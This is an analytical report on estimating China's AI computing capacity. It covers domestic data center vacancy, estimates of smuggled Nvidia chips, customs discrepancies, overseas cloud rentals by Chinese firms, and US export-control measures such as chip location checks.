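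CGTN reports that a national monitoring and dispatch platform had connected 1.37 million petaflops by April 2026. That is about 73% of the official total. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that the ministry has since announced coordinated monitoring across the country, and that officials are trying out "computing banks" and "computing supermarkets" for smaller companies. Pooling capacity makes an outside analyst's job harder, because a company in Shanghai can now run its work in Xinjiang without leasing anything there.

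### Vacancy alongside shortage

In September 2026, Everlyn and colleagues found both high vacancy in Chinese data centers and a shortage of AI capacity. The two can coexist because an empty rack in one building may be no use to a company that needs AI chips in another.

Much of China's data center industry grew up renting a few racks each to many small customers, whereas American developers had long built large campuses for a handful of tenants. A half-empty older building may have room for AI servers but not enough power and cooling, and refitting it takes time and money. Other buildings are suitable but lack chips, which are scarce because of export controls and limited Chinese production.

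Having chips may not be enough either. ChinaTalk's sources said that "high-quality" compute was scarce while "low-quality" compute was plentiful. A developer that needs 10,000 linked chips gains little from 10,000 idle ones spread across 30 cities, or from a cluster that its operator can't keep stable for weeks at a time. Many of its engineers would also have to rewrite software to use Huawei chips. Some of the hardware that companies bought for the training rush of 2023 arrived after they had dropped their plans, which made the mismatch worse.

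Some of the best-known places still have this problem. 郑 and 牟 (2026) write in *从“中国云谷”迈向“世界算谷”* that Hohhot, the city nearest to Horinger, still needs to make better use of its computing capacity.

### Empty halls on an analyst's map

An outside analyst may count an empty hall as a working data center, because the two can look the same from above and owners have commercial reasons to advertise planned capacity. Moving fans or melted snow show that a hall isn't empty, but not how full it is or how heavily its equipment is used.

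Treating every rack in China as full would overstate occupied space by about 40%. The error for a single building can be far larger, and adding up the capacity of individual buildings does not give a reliable total for AI compute.

Analysts can't safely rule out the empty halls either. Chinese developers routinely build a 100-megawatt data center in less than a year, according to Everlyn and colleagues, and Epoch AI assumes that installing servers in a finished building takes about three months. The owner of a suitable empty hall could therefore have AI chips running in months, well before a competitor starting from bare land. Moving the chips there from another site would change where China's compute is located without changing the national total.

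These accounts attribute the overbuilding to subsidies, speculation and misjudged demand, and none suggests that anyone put up empty halls as decoys. But an empty hall left by a failed investment can be as misleading as a deliberate decoy to a rival state trying to work out which buildings matter. China has many more of these halls than any deception programme would need.

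## Customs data, indictments and reseller reports on smuggled chips

China's official capacity figures don't separate smuggled chips from lawfully imported ones. Outside researchers estimate the smuggled share from American indictments, customs records and interviews with Chinese dealers. This evidence leaves little doubt that the trade is large, but it rarely shows which building the chips ended up in.

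Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public estimate, concludes that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is roughly a third of the AI compute physically in China, and eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus. It excludes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Such renting was generally legal when the paper came out in April 2026.

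### Epoch AI's two models

Epoch AI built two models of chip smuggling, one based on known cases of diversion outside China and the other on dealers inside China. A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a Chinese user, so the two models should produce similar estimates.

The diversion model starts from allegations made by prosecutors and journalists about 2024 and 2025. They cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two cases account for almost 90% of that. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. A plea deal supports the figure for one company, Hao Global, but that case involves only 1,776 chips. Epoch AI therefore reduces the alleged total, then raises it again to allow for smuggling that nobody has caught:

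Smuggled compute = alleged compute that really reached China ÷ detection rate

The detection rate is the share of smuggling that has come to light. Nobody has measured it for chips. Epoch AI's central assumption is about 25%, which draws on research into tax evasion (25% detected) and corporate fraud (33%). Epoch AI expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often trace earlier shipments.

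The model's median is about 530,000 H100e. With a detection rate of 25%, that implies that about 130,000 H100e of the alleged chips really arrived, a little under half. Keeping that number fixed shows how much depends on the detection rate:

| Detection rate | Total if 130,000 H100e of the alleged chips arrived | Total if all 282,000 H100e arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,300,000 | 2,820,000 |
| 25% | 520,000 | 1,128,000 |
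| 60% | 217,000 | 470,000 |
| 80% | 163,000 | 353,000 |

The total at a 10% rate is eight times the total at 80%, and little evidence favours one rate over the other. Epoch AI's main text gives 10–80% as its 90% interval for the rate, while a note on the method gives 10–60%. The difference affects only the low end of the estimate.

Epoch AI also calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100e. The diversion model alone doesn't justify that much confidence. Its 90% interval runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million, which implies roughly a one-in-five chance that the total is below 300,000.

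The resale model multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. The assumed ranges for 2024 are 38 to 150 dealers and about 200 to 12,000 chips per dealer. Values near the middle of both ranges (on a logarithmic scale), 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, give a total of 120,000 chips. The two low figures give fewer than 8,000, and the two high figures give 1.8 million.

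The number of dealers comes from newspaper investigations. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and contacted 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips, and its reporter spoke to 11. Because there was less reporting of this kind in 2025, Epoch AI widened its range for that year to 20–200 dealers. It also allowed for much larger dealers between April and July, when the United States was blocking sales of the H20. The Financial Times had reported over $1 billion of chips smuggled in those months, almost $400 million of them from a single seller called Gate of the Era.

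Some buyers arrange their own imports without a dealer. Epoch AI assumes that intermediaries handle about 82% of the chips and scales up the result to cover the rest. This gives about 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI then averages the two simulations, giving more weight to the diversion model. The combined interval is narrower than either model's because some of their errors cancel out. But the two models share some evidence. Five small cases appear in both lists, and the $1 billion of sales that the Financial Times found may include servers from the largest diversion case. The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the published interval.

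### How independent the estimates are

Two earlier estimates came out lower. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% interval of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk's analyst Aqib Zakaria extended that work to 2025. Epoch AI compares the medians in H100e:

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
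|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | None | None |
| ChinaTalk | Uses CNAS | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

The ChinaTalk row ends at 452,000, while the smuggled part of ChinaTalk's national total is about 410,000, because medians of lopsided distributions don't add up exactly. Replacing the 410,000 with Epoch AI's figure would raise the national total from 2.8 million to about 3.05 million H100e, still well inside ChinaTalk's interval.

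Two of the three estimates draw on the third, from CNAS, so they don't independently confirm it. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 as the starting point for 2025, and Epoch AI's resale model takes its 2024 range for dealers and most of its assumptions about their sales from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. Only Epoch AI's diversion model is largely independent of CNAS.

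Most of the remaining disagreement is about which chips the smugglers moved. For 2025, Epoch AI's chip count is 30% higher than ChinaTalk's, but its figure in H100e is 54% higher. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled that year were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, such as the B200, while ChinaTalk assumes that more of them were older H100s.

### Supermicro and Megaspeed

The largest case concerns Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The US Justice Department has accused several of its employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through a front company. Epoch AI estimates that the servers contained about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e.

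The indictment explicitly says that $510 million worth of the servers reached China in April and May 2025. With the same mix of chips, that would be about 29,000 H100e. But it also alleges that a network of brokers moved most of the servers to China, because the front company could not store or use so many. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of them arrived.

Prosecutors can use evidence that outside researchers could never collect, such as the encrypted messages described in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). But such evidence can take a long time to become public. The Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the indictment was made public, so investigators may already know of other schemes that are missing from every public estimate.

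The second case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the servers at Megaspeed's sites, it counted the equivalent of about 86,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the missing 50,000 were B200s, in which case they would amount to about 111,000 H100e, more than all of Horinger.

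Chips in transit, in storage or on their way to another lawful buyer could explain some of the gap. In Epoch AI's model, the number that reached China ranges from zero to all 50,000. Megaspeed is under US investigation. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, found that the company has a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

At a detection rate of 25%, the model multiplies every detected chip by four, so the diversion estimate could change by as much as 440,000 H100e depending on whether Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. Multiplying the largest cases by four may also overstate the total, because a scheme worth billions of dollars involves many people and leaves many records. Investigators are more likely to find it than a dealer who sells a few servers a month.

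### Customs records

Each international shipment should appear in two countries' official statistics, as an export from one and an import into the other. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared the two records for servers shipped from Malaysia to China in 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

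Smuggling would produce a gap like this. Smugglers have to deceive customs officers in Malaysia, which has required permits for shipments of American AI chips since 2025, but they have less reason to lie on arrival in China, where selling the chips is legal. Malaysian seizures fit this explanation. In June 2026 customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport stopped 72 servers declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In October they intercepted another shipment, worth about $12 million and falsely declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

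Some of the $3.2 billion gap may have innocent causes. If a company assembles a server in Malaysia and ships it through Singapore, China may record the import as Malaysian while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. The two countries may also classify or value the same goods differently, and the figures cover ordinary servers as well as those with AI chips. But these problems seem unlikely to explain all of the gap, because Malaysia's figure is less than a sixth of China's.

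The servers in the Supermicro case cost about $31,000 per chip. At that price, $3.2 billion would pay for about 100,000 chips, or for 50,000 to 70,000 at black-market prices, which Epoch AI thinks could be 1.5 to 2 times as high. These totals are between a tenth and a quarter of the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate for the two years. Epoch AI published the customs comparison five months after its smuggling model, so the comparison is a useful check on the claim that the trade is large. Adding its chips to the model's total could count some of them twice, because Megaspeed or Supermicro's customers may have imported them.

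Searching for individual shipments finds far less. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, enough for about 430 chips at the Supermicro price, or fewer than one in a thousand of Epoch AI's total. C4ADS counted only chips that the records mention explicitly and thinks its findings almost certainly understate the trade. A falsely declared shipment would not show up in this kind of search but would still add to the gap between the two countries' totals.

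### The Blackwell chips in Shanghai

On November 27, 2026, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center called the Yangtze River Delta Project. The Business Times carried the report as *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Huang founded Megaspeed. The United States has always required a licence to ship Blackwell chips to China.

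The evidence came from loan documents. Shanghai Shuoyao had offered a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell Ultra chips, as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million), and the filing included the rack's serial number. The reporters looked it up in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built the rack (Stan 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*). A second firm, Shanghai Kezhan, had listed a GB200 server, which also uses Blackwell chips, and 32 H200 servers when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025.

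Gigabyte at first declined to name its customer. A few days later, a spokesperson said the company had shipped the server to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai* (2026). This supports the serial-number evidence and identifies one stop on the route, but not who took the server from Malaysia to Shanghai.

Slashdot's *Chinese Data Center Tied to Alice Huang* (2026) quotes more of Bloomberg's evidence about the building. In 2024 Megaspeed showed investors a picture of the project as its largest data center, without naming the country. Construction plans also gave the site's total computing power and electricity supply. Bloomberg judged that Chinese chips would have great difficulty delivering that much computing with so little electricity. This test is useful because Huawei's chips need far more electricity than Nvidia's for the same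 peak performance. But it only shows what the developer planned to install, and the plans for Yiwu in Xinjiang also specified Nvidia chips that may never have arrived.

The chips in the loan documents amount to less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's estimate of all smuggled compute. The rack and the 32 servers come to roughly 440 H100e, assuming a Blackwell Ultra counts about the same as a B200 and each H200 server has eight chips. The GB200 server would add at most 180 more, even if it were a full rack. The building may hold many more chips that nobody has pledged for a loan.

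Shuoyao describes its links with Megaspeed as ordinary commercial cooperation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had once claimed that such systems were too big to smuggle, as a full rack can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. Six days after the report, he told the Senate Banking Committee: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He also maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He wrote in his statement that the company had not knowingly sold chips to firms that diverted them (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

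In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken the company's advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The admission is somewhat more credible because it was against Nvidia's interest, but it doesn't improve estimates of how many chips there are or where they are. Nvidia's internal records might improve those estimates. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that the company preserve all documents on the matter, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

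### From the border to a building

Customs data can show that chips entered China, but an importer can sell them to anyone in the country, so even the best analysis of the data produces only national figures. For example, a data explorer listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips China makes itself.

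Dealers know more about their customers, but many of them are small buyers. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. If every order were for 300 chips, selling the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate would take more than 1,500 orders. At the rates in Epoch AI's American data, 300 H100s need less than 400 kilowatts, which is under 0.2% of the IT power of VNET's campus at Ulanqab. They could sit in one rented room that no satellite search would find.

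The two largest diversion cases involve tens of thousands of chips each, and some of those may have gone to a few big buyers. Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence whether China has a thousand small clusters of smuggled chips or several clusters large enough for frontier training. For a rival state, that difference matters more than whether the total is 500,000 or 700,000 H100e.

The cases that identify an end user are mostly small. A broker who calls himself William arranged a $120 million order of about 2,400 chips for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. C4ADS found at least 56 restricted chips, costing $1.7 million, in university and research contracts. The buyers ordered them between July 2025 and January 2026 as part of much larger contracts with suppliers that lacked credentials. Those records name the buyer, which usually narrows the chips' location to a few campuses.

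Inspections outside China don't always help either. In December 2025 The Information reported that smugglers had installed Nvidia servers in data centers in countries where the chips were legal, waited until the suppliers inspected them, then dismantled the servers and shipped them to China. DeepSeek reportedly used chips smuggled this way. Nvidia called the idea far-fetched and said it had seen no evidence of such "phantom data centers".

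William's order was large enough to require a visit from Nvidia staff, who wanted to check that the buyer had installed the equipment properly. If the report is right, every document up to the inspection could be accurate. The invoice, the import record and the inspector's notes would all place the chips in the first country. But an inspection shows only where a server is on one day, and an analyst who relied on these records would count the chips there long after they had left. The next public record might be a false customs declaration or a loan filing in Shanghai a year later.

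Governments along the route have trouble supplying the missing information. Malaysian officials would not name the origin or destination of the servers they seized in October (Popular AI, *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers*, 2026). On December 1 a Malaysian minister said the authorities lacked proper records of who buys chips in the country, and Malaysia asked the United States for the importers' names (CNA, *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*, 2026).

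### Chip location checks

Repeated checks on the chips themselves could reveal when a server leaves the site where inspectors saw it. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the draft: facility inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips.

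The third option could work by timing a chip's replies. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a digital signature that only it can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Shanghai is nearly 4,000 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip moved from Malaysia to Shanghai would take at least about 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur, however good its connection.

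Timing checks are much better at showing that a chip has left a country than at showing where it went. A late reply could come from a distant chip or a slow network, and a smuggler can disconnect the chip so that it doesn't reply at all. If a chip stopped replying, officials would learn that something was wrong months or years before a loan filing might reveal it, but they wouldn't know which Chinese building to look at. The checks would also miss Chinese-made chips and any smuggled chips already in China that lack the feature. The results would probably go to the US government or the manufacturer, so public researchers might learn little from them.

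Nvidia has publicly objected mainly on security grounds, arguing in an August 2025 blog post that building backdoors or kill switches into chips would give hackers a way to attack them. That argument is weaker against a location check, which doesn't need the ability to switch a chip off. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

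Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately gave him a different answer about technical safeguards: "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) notes that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions about it. Foster has an interest in showing that his bill is practical, but his account is plausible because the method uses ordinary network timing and cryptography.

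The bill has advanced as part of a larger package. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move in July to add three export control measures to the annual defence bill. Scott first signalled support for the chip measures on December 3, the day of Huang's testimony, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). His was the last approval congressional leaders needed to include them, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of December 5, Congress had not passed the defence bill.

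## Chinese use of data centers and cloud services abroad

A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia or Norway and train models on them over a network. American law generally allowed this until November 19, 2026, because export controls covered the sale and shipment of chips but not their use. ChinaTalk estimates that rented compute is the largest part of China's compute supply, ahead of the chips China makes itself.

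### Halls, clusters and cloud accounts

The simplest arrangement is to lease a whole data hall. A tenant in China usually brings its own servers, but a Chinese tenant abroad can't freely do that with the best American chips, because the US licence requirement for Chinese buyers also applies outside China. A hall that ByteDance leases in Malaysia may therefore contain ordinary servers, chips too weak to fall under the export controls, or Nvidia chips that belong to a third company. Landlords often publish a site's capacity but tend not to name the tenant.

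In a dedicated cluster, a cloud company outside China buys and owns the chips but reserves them for one customer, who may pay about as much as it would to buy the hardware. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal from December 2025 that gave Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. That is $80,000 per chip, while a similar cluster in Malaysia was expected to cost roughly $69,000 per chip to build. Deals of this size need loans and large server orders, so lenders, suppliers and investors know about them, and some talk to journalists.

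Ordinary cloud rental leaves the least public evidence. The cloud company owns the chips and divides them among many customers, who may use them for an hour or several years. A customer can move its work to another of the provider's data centers without signing a lease or ordering a server, and a data center with Chinese customers looks the same from outside as one without them.

Some cases involve several companies at one site. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The Malaysian group YTL owns the data center. An analyst who knew only that YTL owned it would have had no reason to connect it with Alibaba.

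### Deals in Southeast Asia and elsewhere

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia (carried in the Irish Times as *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*). It cited two people with direct knowledge of the matter, who said that training abroad had increased steadily since the United States restricted sales of the H20 in April 2025. Chinese companies typically leased capacity in data centers owned and operated by non-Chinese companies. DeepSeek was an exception. It had built up a large cluster of Nvidia chips before the export bans and was training in China.

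The report is unusually good evidence of how rented chips were being used, which can rarely be learned from buildings or sales figures. But it did not identify any site or give the number of chips, and neither Alibaba nor ByteDance responded to questions.

In March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. At 2.5 H100e each, the chips would equal 90,000 H100e, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus. Aolani would install them in about 500 racks, and the hardware would cost more than $2.5 billion. Aolani said that its customers did not own the chips or have any claim on them. ByteDance wanted the cluster for research and customers outside China.

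ByteDance had been renting H100 servers from Aolani in Malaysia since February 2025, which makes the larger plan more credible. Nvidia had no objection to the deal and said it complied with US rules. But TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026) reports that Aolani had previously operated only about $100 million of hardware, so it was planning to grow about 25-fold. The 36,000-chip figure is therefore good evidence of what ByteDance wanted but weaker evidence of what Aolani has installed.

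Other deals have since become public. *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report on Nscale, a British cloud company whose Chinese customers include ByteDance and Tencent. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes an earlier Nscale deal in Norway.

| User | Provider and place | Chips | Approximate H100e | Source |
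|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia (planned) | 36,000 B200s | 90,000 | The Decoder |
| Tencent | A Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 B200s | 37,500 | Carnegie Endowment |
| ByteDance | Indonesia (in talks) | Over 7,000 B200s | 17,500 | The Decoder |
| Tencent | Nscale, Indonesia | 6,000 GB300s | 15,000 | AIAIAI.FYI |
| ByteDance | Nscale, Norway | Over 2,000 B200s | 5,000 | Morales |

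These deals add up to about 165,000 H100e if each GB300 counts as one B200. That is only a sixth of ChinaTalk's estimate, even though the total includes deals that are still planned or under discussion. The table gives the country for only four of the clusters, since a Japanese provider may keep its chips outside Japan.

Investment announcements cover more places but give less detail about chips. This year Thailand approved a TikTok project worth 842 billion baht ($24.8 billion) to add servers, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). The total doesn't separate spending on AI chips from spending on buildings and the ordinary servers that a video service needs. The cloud businesses of Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent have also set up in Thailand. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly weighs expanding its Brazil data center project* (2026)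 reported that in early November ByteDance was looking for developers for a possible second phase of its data center project at the Brazilian port of Pecém.

There is less evidence about the Gulf. The Financial Times said in 2025 that Chinese companies were expanding their access to data centers in the Middle East, but gave no example. American pressure has weakened some ties between the Gulf and China. In 2024, according to The Decoder, the US government made G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, sell its stakes in ByteDance and other Chinese firms. If G42 had refused, it would have risked losing its supply of Nvidia chips and a planned $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft.

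### DayOne's campus at Nusajaya

The largest overseas site that may serve Chinese companies is in Johor Bahru, Malaysia. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates that the data center company DayOne has 473 megawatts of IT power and 584,000 H100e there, at a capital cost of $17.9 billion. VNET's campus at Ulanqab, the largest site Epoch AI has measured in China, has a little under half as much power and about a fifth of the compute.

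Epoch AI's estimate grew in steps as DayOne added buildings:

| Date | Buildings in operation | IT power | H100e | Main evidence for the latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 1–2 | 50 MW | 34,000 | DayOne's statements |
| January 2026 | 1–6 | 240 MW | 282,000 | Buildings looked complete |
| October 2026 | 1–10 | 473 MW | 584,000 | Forecast from their state in April |

The last step accounts for more than half of the total. In April 2026, Buildings 7 to 10 looked mostly complete, with some work still under way at the edges. Epoch AI assumed DayOne would need three months to finish them and another three to fill them with running servers. The latest high-resolution satellite image is from March 27. A similar rule was wrong by more than ten months for two buildings at Horinger, so the October figure could easily be too high.

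Epoch AI had more evidence for the earlier buildings, including drone pictures. It could also compare its figures with a statement from DayOne that 390 megawatts were "in service" in Johor on January 30. That figure includes a second, smaller campus and three older buildings at Nusajaya. Epoch AI leaves out the older buildings because reports described the second phase as the first data center in the region to support large-scale AI computing. The 240 megawatts it counted in January are consistent with DayOne's larger total, but the comparison can't confirm the power of any one building.

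The chip type is again an assumption. Epoch AI thinks the campus uses H100s and B300s, a newer Nvidia chip. Its figures work out to about 1.5 kilowatts per H100e in the first two buildings and 0.8 in the rest, so it apparently assumes the H100s are in those two. If H100s filled the whole campus, the total would be about 320,000 H100e instead of 584,000.

Neither problem changes the comparison with China. Even if only the first six buildings were running and all of them held H100s, the campus would have about 163,000 H100e, a third more than Ulanqab. It would have less than Ulanqab only if its halls were largely empty.

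Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips at Nusajaya as unknown, and nobody has shown publicly how much of the campus Chinese companies use. There is reason to suspect they use a lot of it. Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese firms dominate the market for renting compute in Southeast Asia, and ChinaTalk's list of overseas clusters includes a large one in Johor that Oracle runs for ByteDance. But neither source shows who uses the chips at Nusajaya. Chinese companies could be using anywhere from none to 584,000 H100e there, and the upper figure is more than half of ChinaTalk's central estimate for all rented compute.

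Analysts know this campus's address, power supply and construction history better than those of most sites in China, but they still can't say whether it should count as Chinese compute.

### Estimates of the total

ChinaTalk's 90% interval for rented compute is 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e. The Oracle cluster is the largest source of uncertainty, and Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia also have wide ranges. The range is narrow for a few users, such as INF Tech, whose chip count ChinaTalk could confirm. For American, European and other Asian data centers, the author relied partly on tender documents. He thinks outsiders know least about "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. This is because he has heard many stories of Chinese customers pressing neoclouds for capacity but doesn't know how many neoclouds agreed.

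*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) aims to bound the amount rather than give a central estimate. Its lower bound is 670,000 H100e, and its upper bound is about 9 million.

The upper bound starts from the roughly 20 million H100e of AI chips that American designers sold between 2022 and the end of 2025. King removes chips that went to China or to companies without a cloud business, which leaves about 16 million. Subtracting the compute that cloud companies reserve for leading American AI developers leaves 11 million. Further deductions for smaller buyers leave about 9 million H100e that anyone can rent. Chinese companies could reach that bound only if no other cloud customer rented any of it.

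The lower bound is the total of the rentals journalists have reported. King thinks the true figure is probably close to it, if the reports are accurate. That estimate seems a little low, since reporters are unlikely to have found every deal. But some of the reported deals were still plans when King wrote in May 2026, which should make the true figure lower.

ChinaTalk's central estimate is about 50% above King's lower bound. It supports King's figure less than an independent estimate would, because both rely on many of the same news reports about the same deals. If ByteDance has far fewer chips in Johor than the press has reported, both figures are too high.

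Leased power capacity provides a separate, rough check on ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.03 million H100e. Everlyn and colleagues project that Chinese cloud and internet companies will double their overseas leasing between 2026 and 2029, to about 4 gigawatts, which implies about 2 gigawatts in 2026. That much compute would need only about 0.83 gigawatts at Nusajaya's 0.81 kilowatts per H100e, so the companies have leased more than enough power for ChinaTalk's estimate. But the check can't rule out a much larger number, and much of the leased capacity probably runs shopping sites and TikTok.

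The leasing figure also omits the chips that Chinese companies rent from Western clouds, which Everlyn and colleagues estimate number in the hundreds of thousands. They published their projection of 4 gigawatts for 2029 in September 2026, two months before the new American rule on remote access. That projection now looks too high, at least for data centers with American chips, unless the United States grants many licenses.

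### Missing customer records

Cloud companies know who pays them, but they have commercial reasons to keep the names private and have had no general duty to report them. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served companies headquartered in China, and none would say. King knows of no provider that gives the US government this figure. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required American providers to identify their foreign customers, but it never took effect.

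Nscale's Norwegian deal shows how a customer's identity can still become public indirectly. When Nscale was preparing to list its shares in the United States, a supporting document identified a Singaporean company called Spring as a significant customer. Nscale's filings did not mention ByteDance directly, but Spring is a ByteDance subsidiary and brought in 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, Morales reports. A customer that large is hard to leave out of a prospectus. If the same 2,000 chips had brought in 3% of Nscale's revenue, or if Nscale had stayed private, the public might never have learned who was using them.

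Even a complete customer list would not show who ultimately uses the capacity or for what. A provider may sell capacity to a broker who resells it, and a subsidiary in Singapore may be serving engineers in Beijing or TikTok users in Jakarta. To distinguish Chinese frontier training from other uses, an investigator would need the provider's records of what each customer ran.

The new American rule should produce better records. The Bureau of Industry and Security says data centers and chip exporters now have to investigate their customers' owners, including indirect ones. Licence applicants will also have to identify the customer. But this information will go to the Commerce Department, so it may improve the US government's estimates without improving public ones.

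### Limits on training abroad

Chinese data rules already keep some AI work in China. Industry insiders told the Financial Times that Chinese technology companies are not allowed to move private data out of the country. A company adapting a model with a Chinese client's records therefore has to do so in China. The restriction matters less for the first stage of training, which relies heavily on public text, and for models that serve users in other countries.

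Distance is a weaker obstacle. The chips in a training cluster constantly exchange results, but they do so inside the data center. Engineers in Hangzhou only have to send data and instructions and collect the results, and a delay of 40 milliseconds would hardly affect that. Delays would matter if a company tried to join clusters in several countries for a single run. The Financial Times report also suggests that Alibaba and ByteDance had found training in Southeast Asia practical. ChinaTalk wrote that network delays probably prevent Chinese companies from using rented compute for large-scale training, but a reader objected, probably correctly, that delays between China and the data center shouldn't matter and that data rules were the more likely barrier.

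American rules have been the less predictable constraint. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped how many chips most countries could import. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) puts the cap at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s per country between 2025 and 2027, or up to twice that for a country that aligned its own controls with American ones. Cloud companies vetted by the US government could have exceeded it. Epoch AI estimates that Nusajaya alone has added about 550,000 H100e since the start of 2025, or 11 times the basic cap. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and Chinese leasing stayed legal.

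Congress considered a different approach in the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export control law to the use of chips over a network. ChinaTalk expressed hope that the bill would lead to reporting on Chinese customers. The November 2026 rule serves much the same aim by requiring licences for chips going into data centers with large Chinese customers.

The threshold, about 760 H100s, equals roughly 300 B200s, or just over four of the hundreds of racks that Aolani planned to install. According to Morrison Foerster, a provider can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips among several buildings, because it applies across all data centers that share work over a network. An owner that imported chips to serve a European bank also needs a licence if it later wants to offer Tencent more than the threshold.

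The exemption for recommendation systems will be hard to police. ByteDance clearly needs such systems, since TikTok chooses videos for users all over the world. Some of the chips that run them could also train a language model, and the building would look the same. The cluster's operator, or an official with access to its records, would have to check which job was running.

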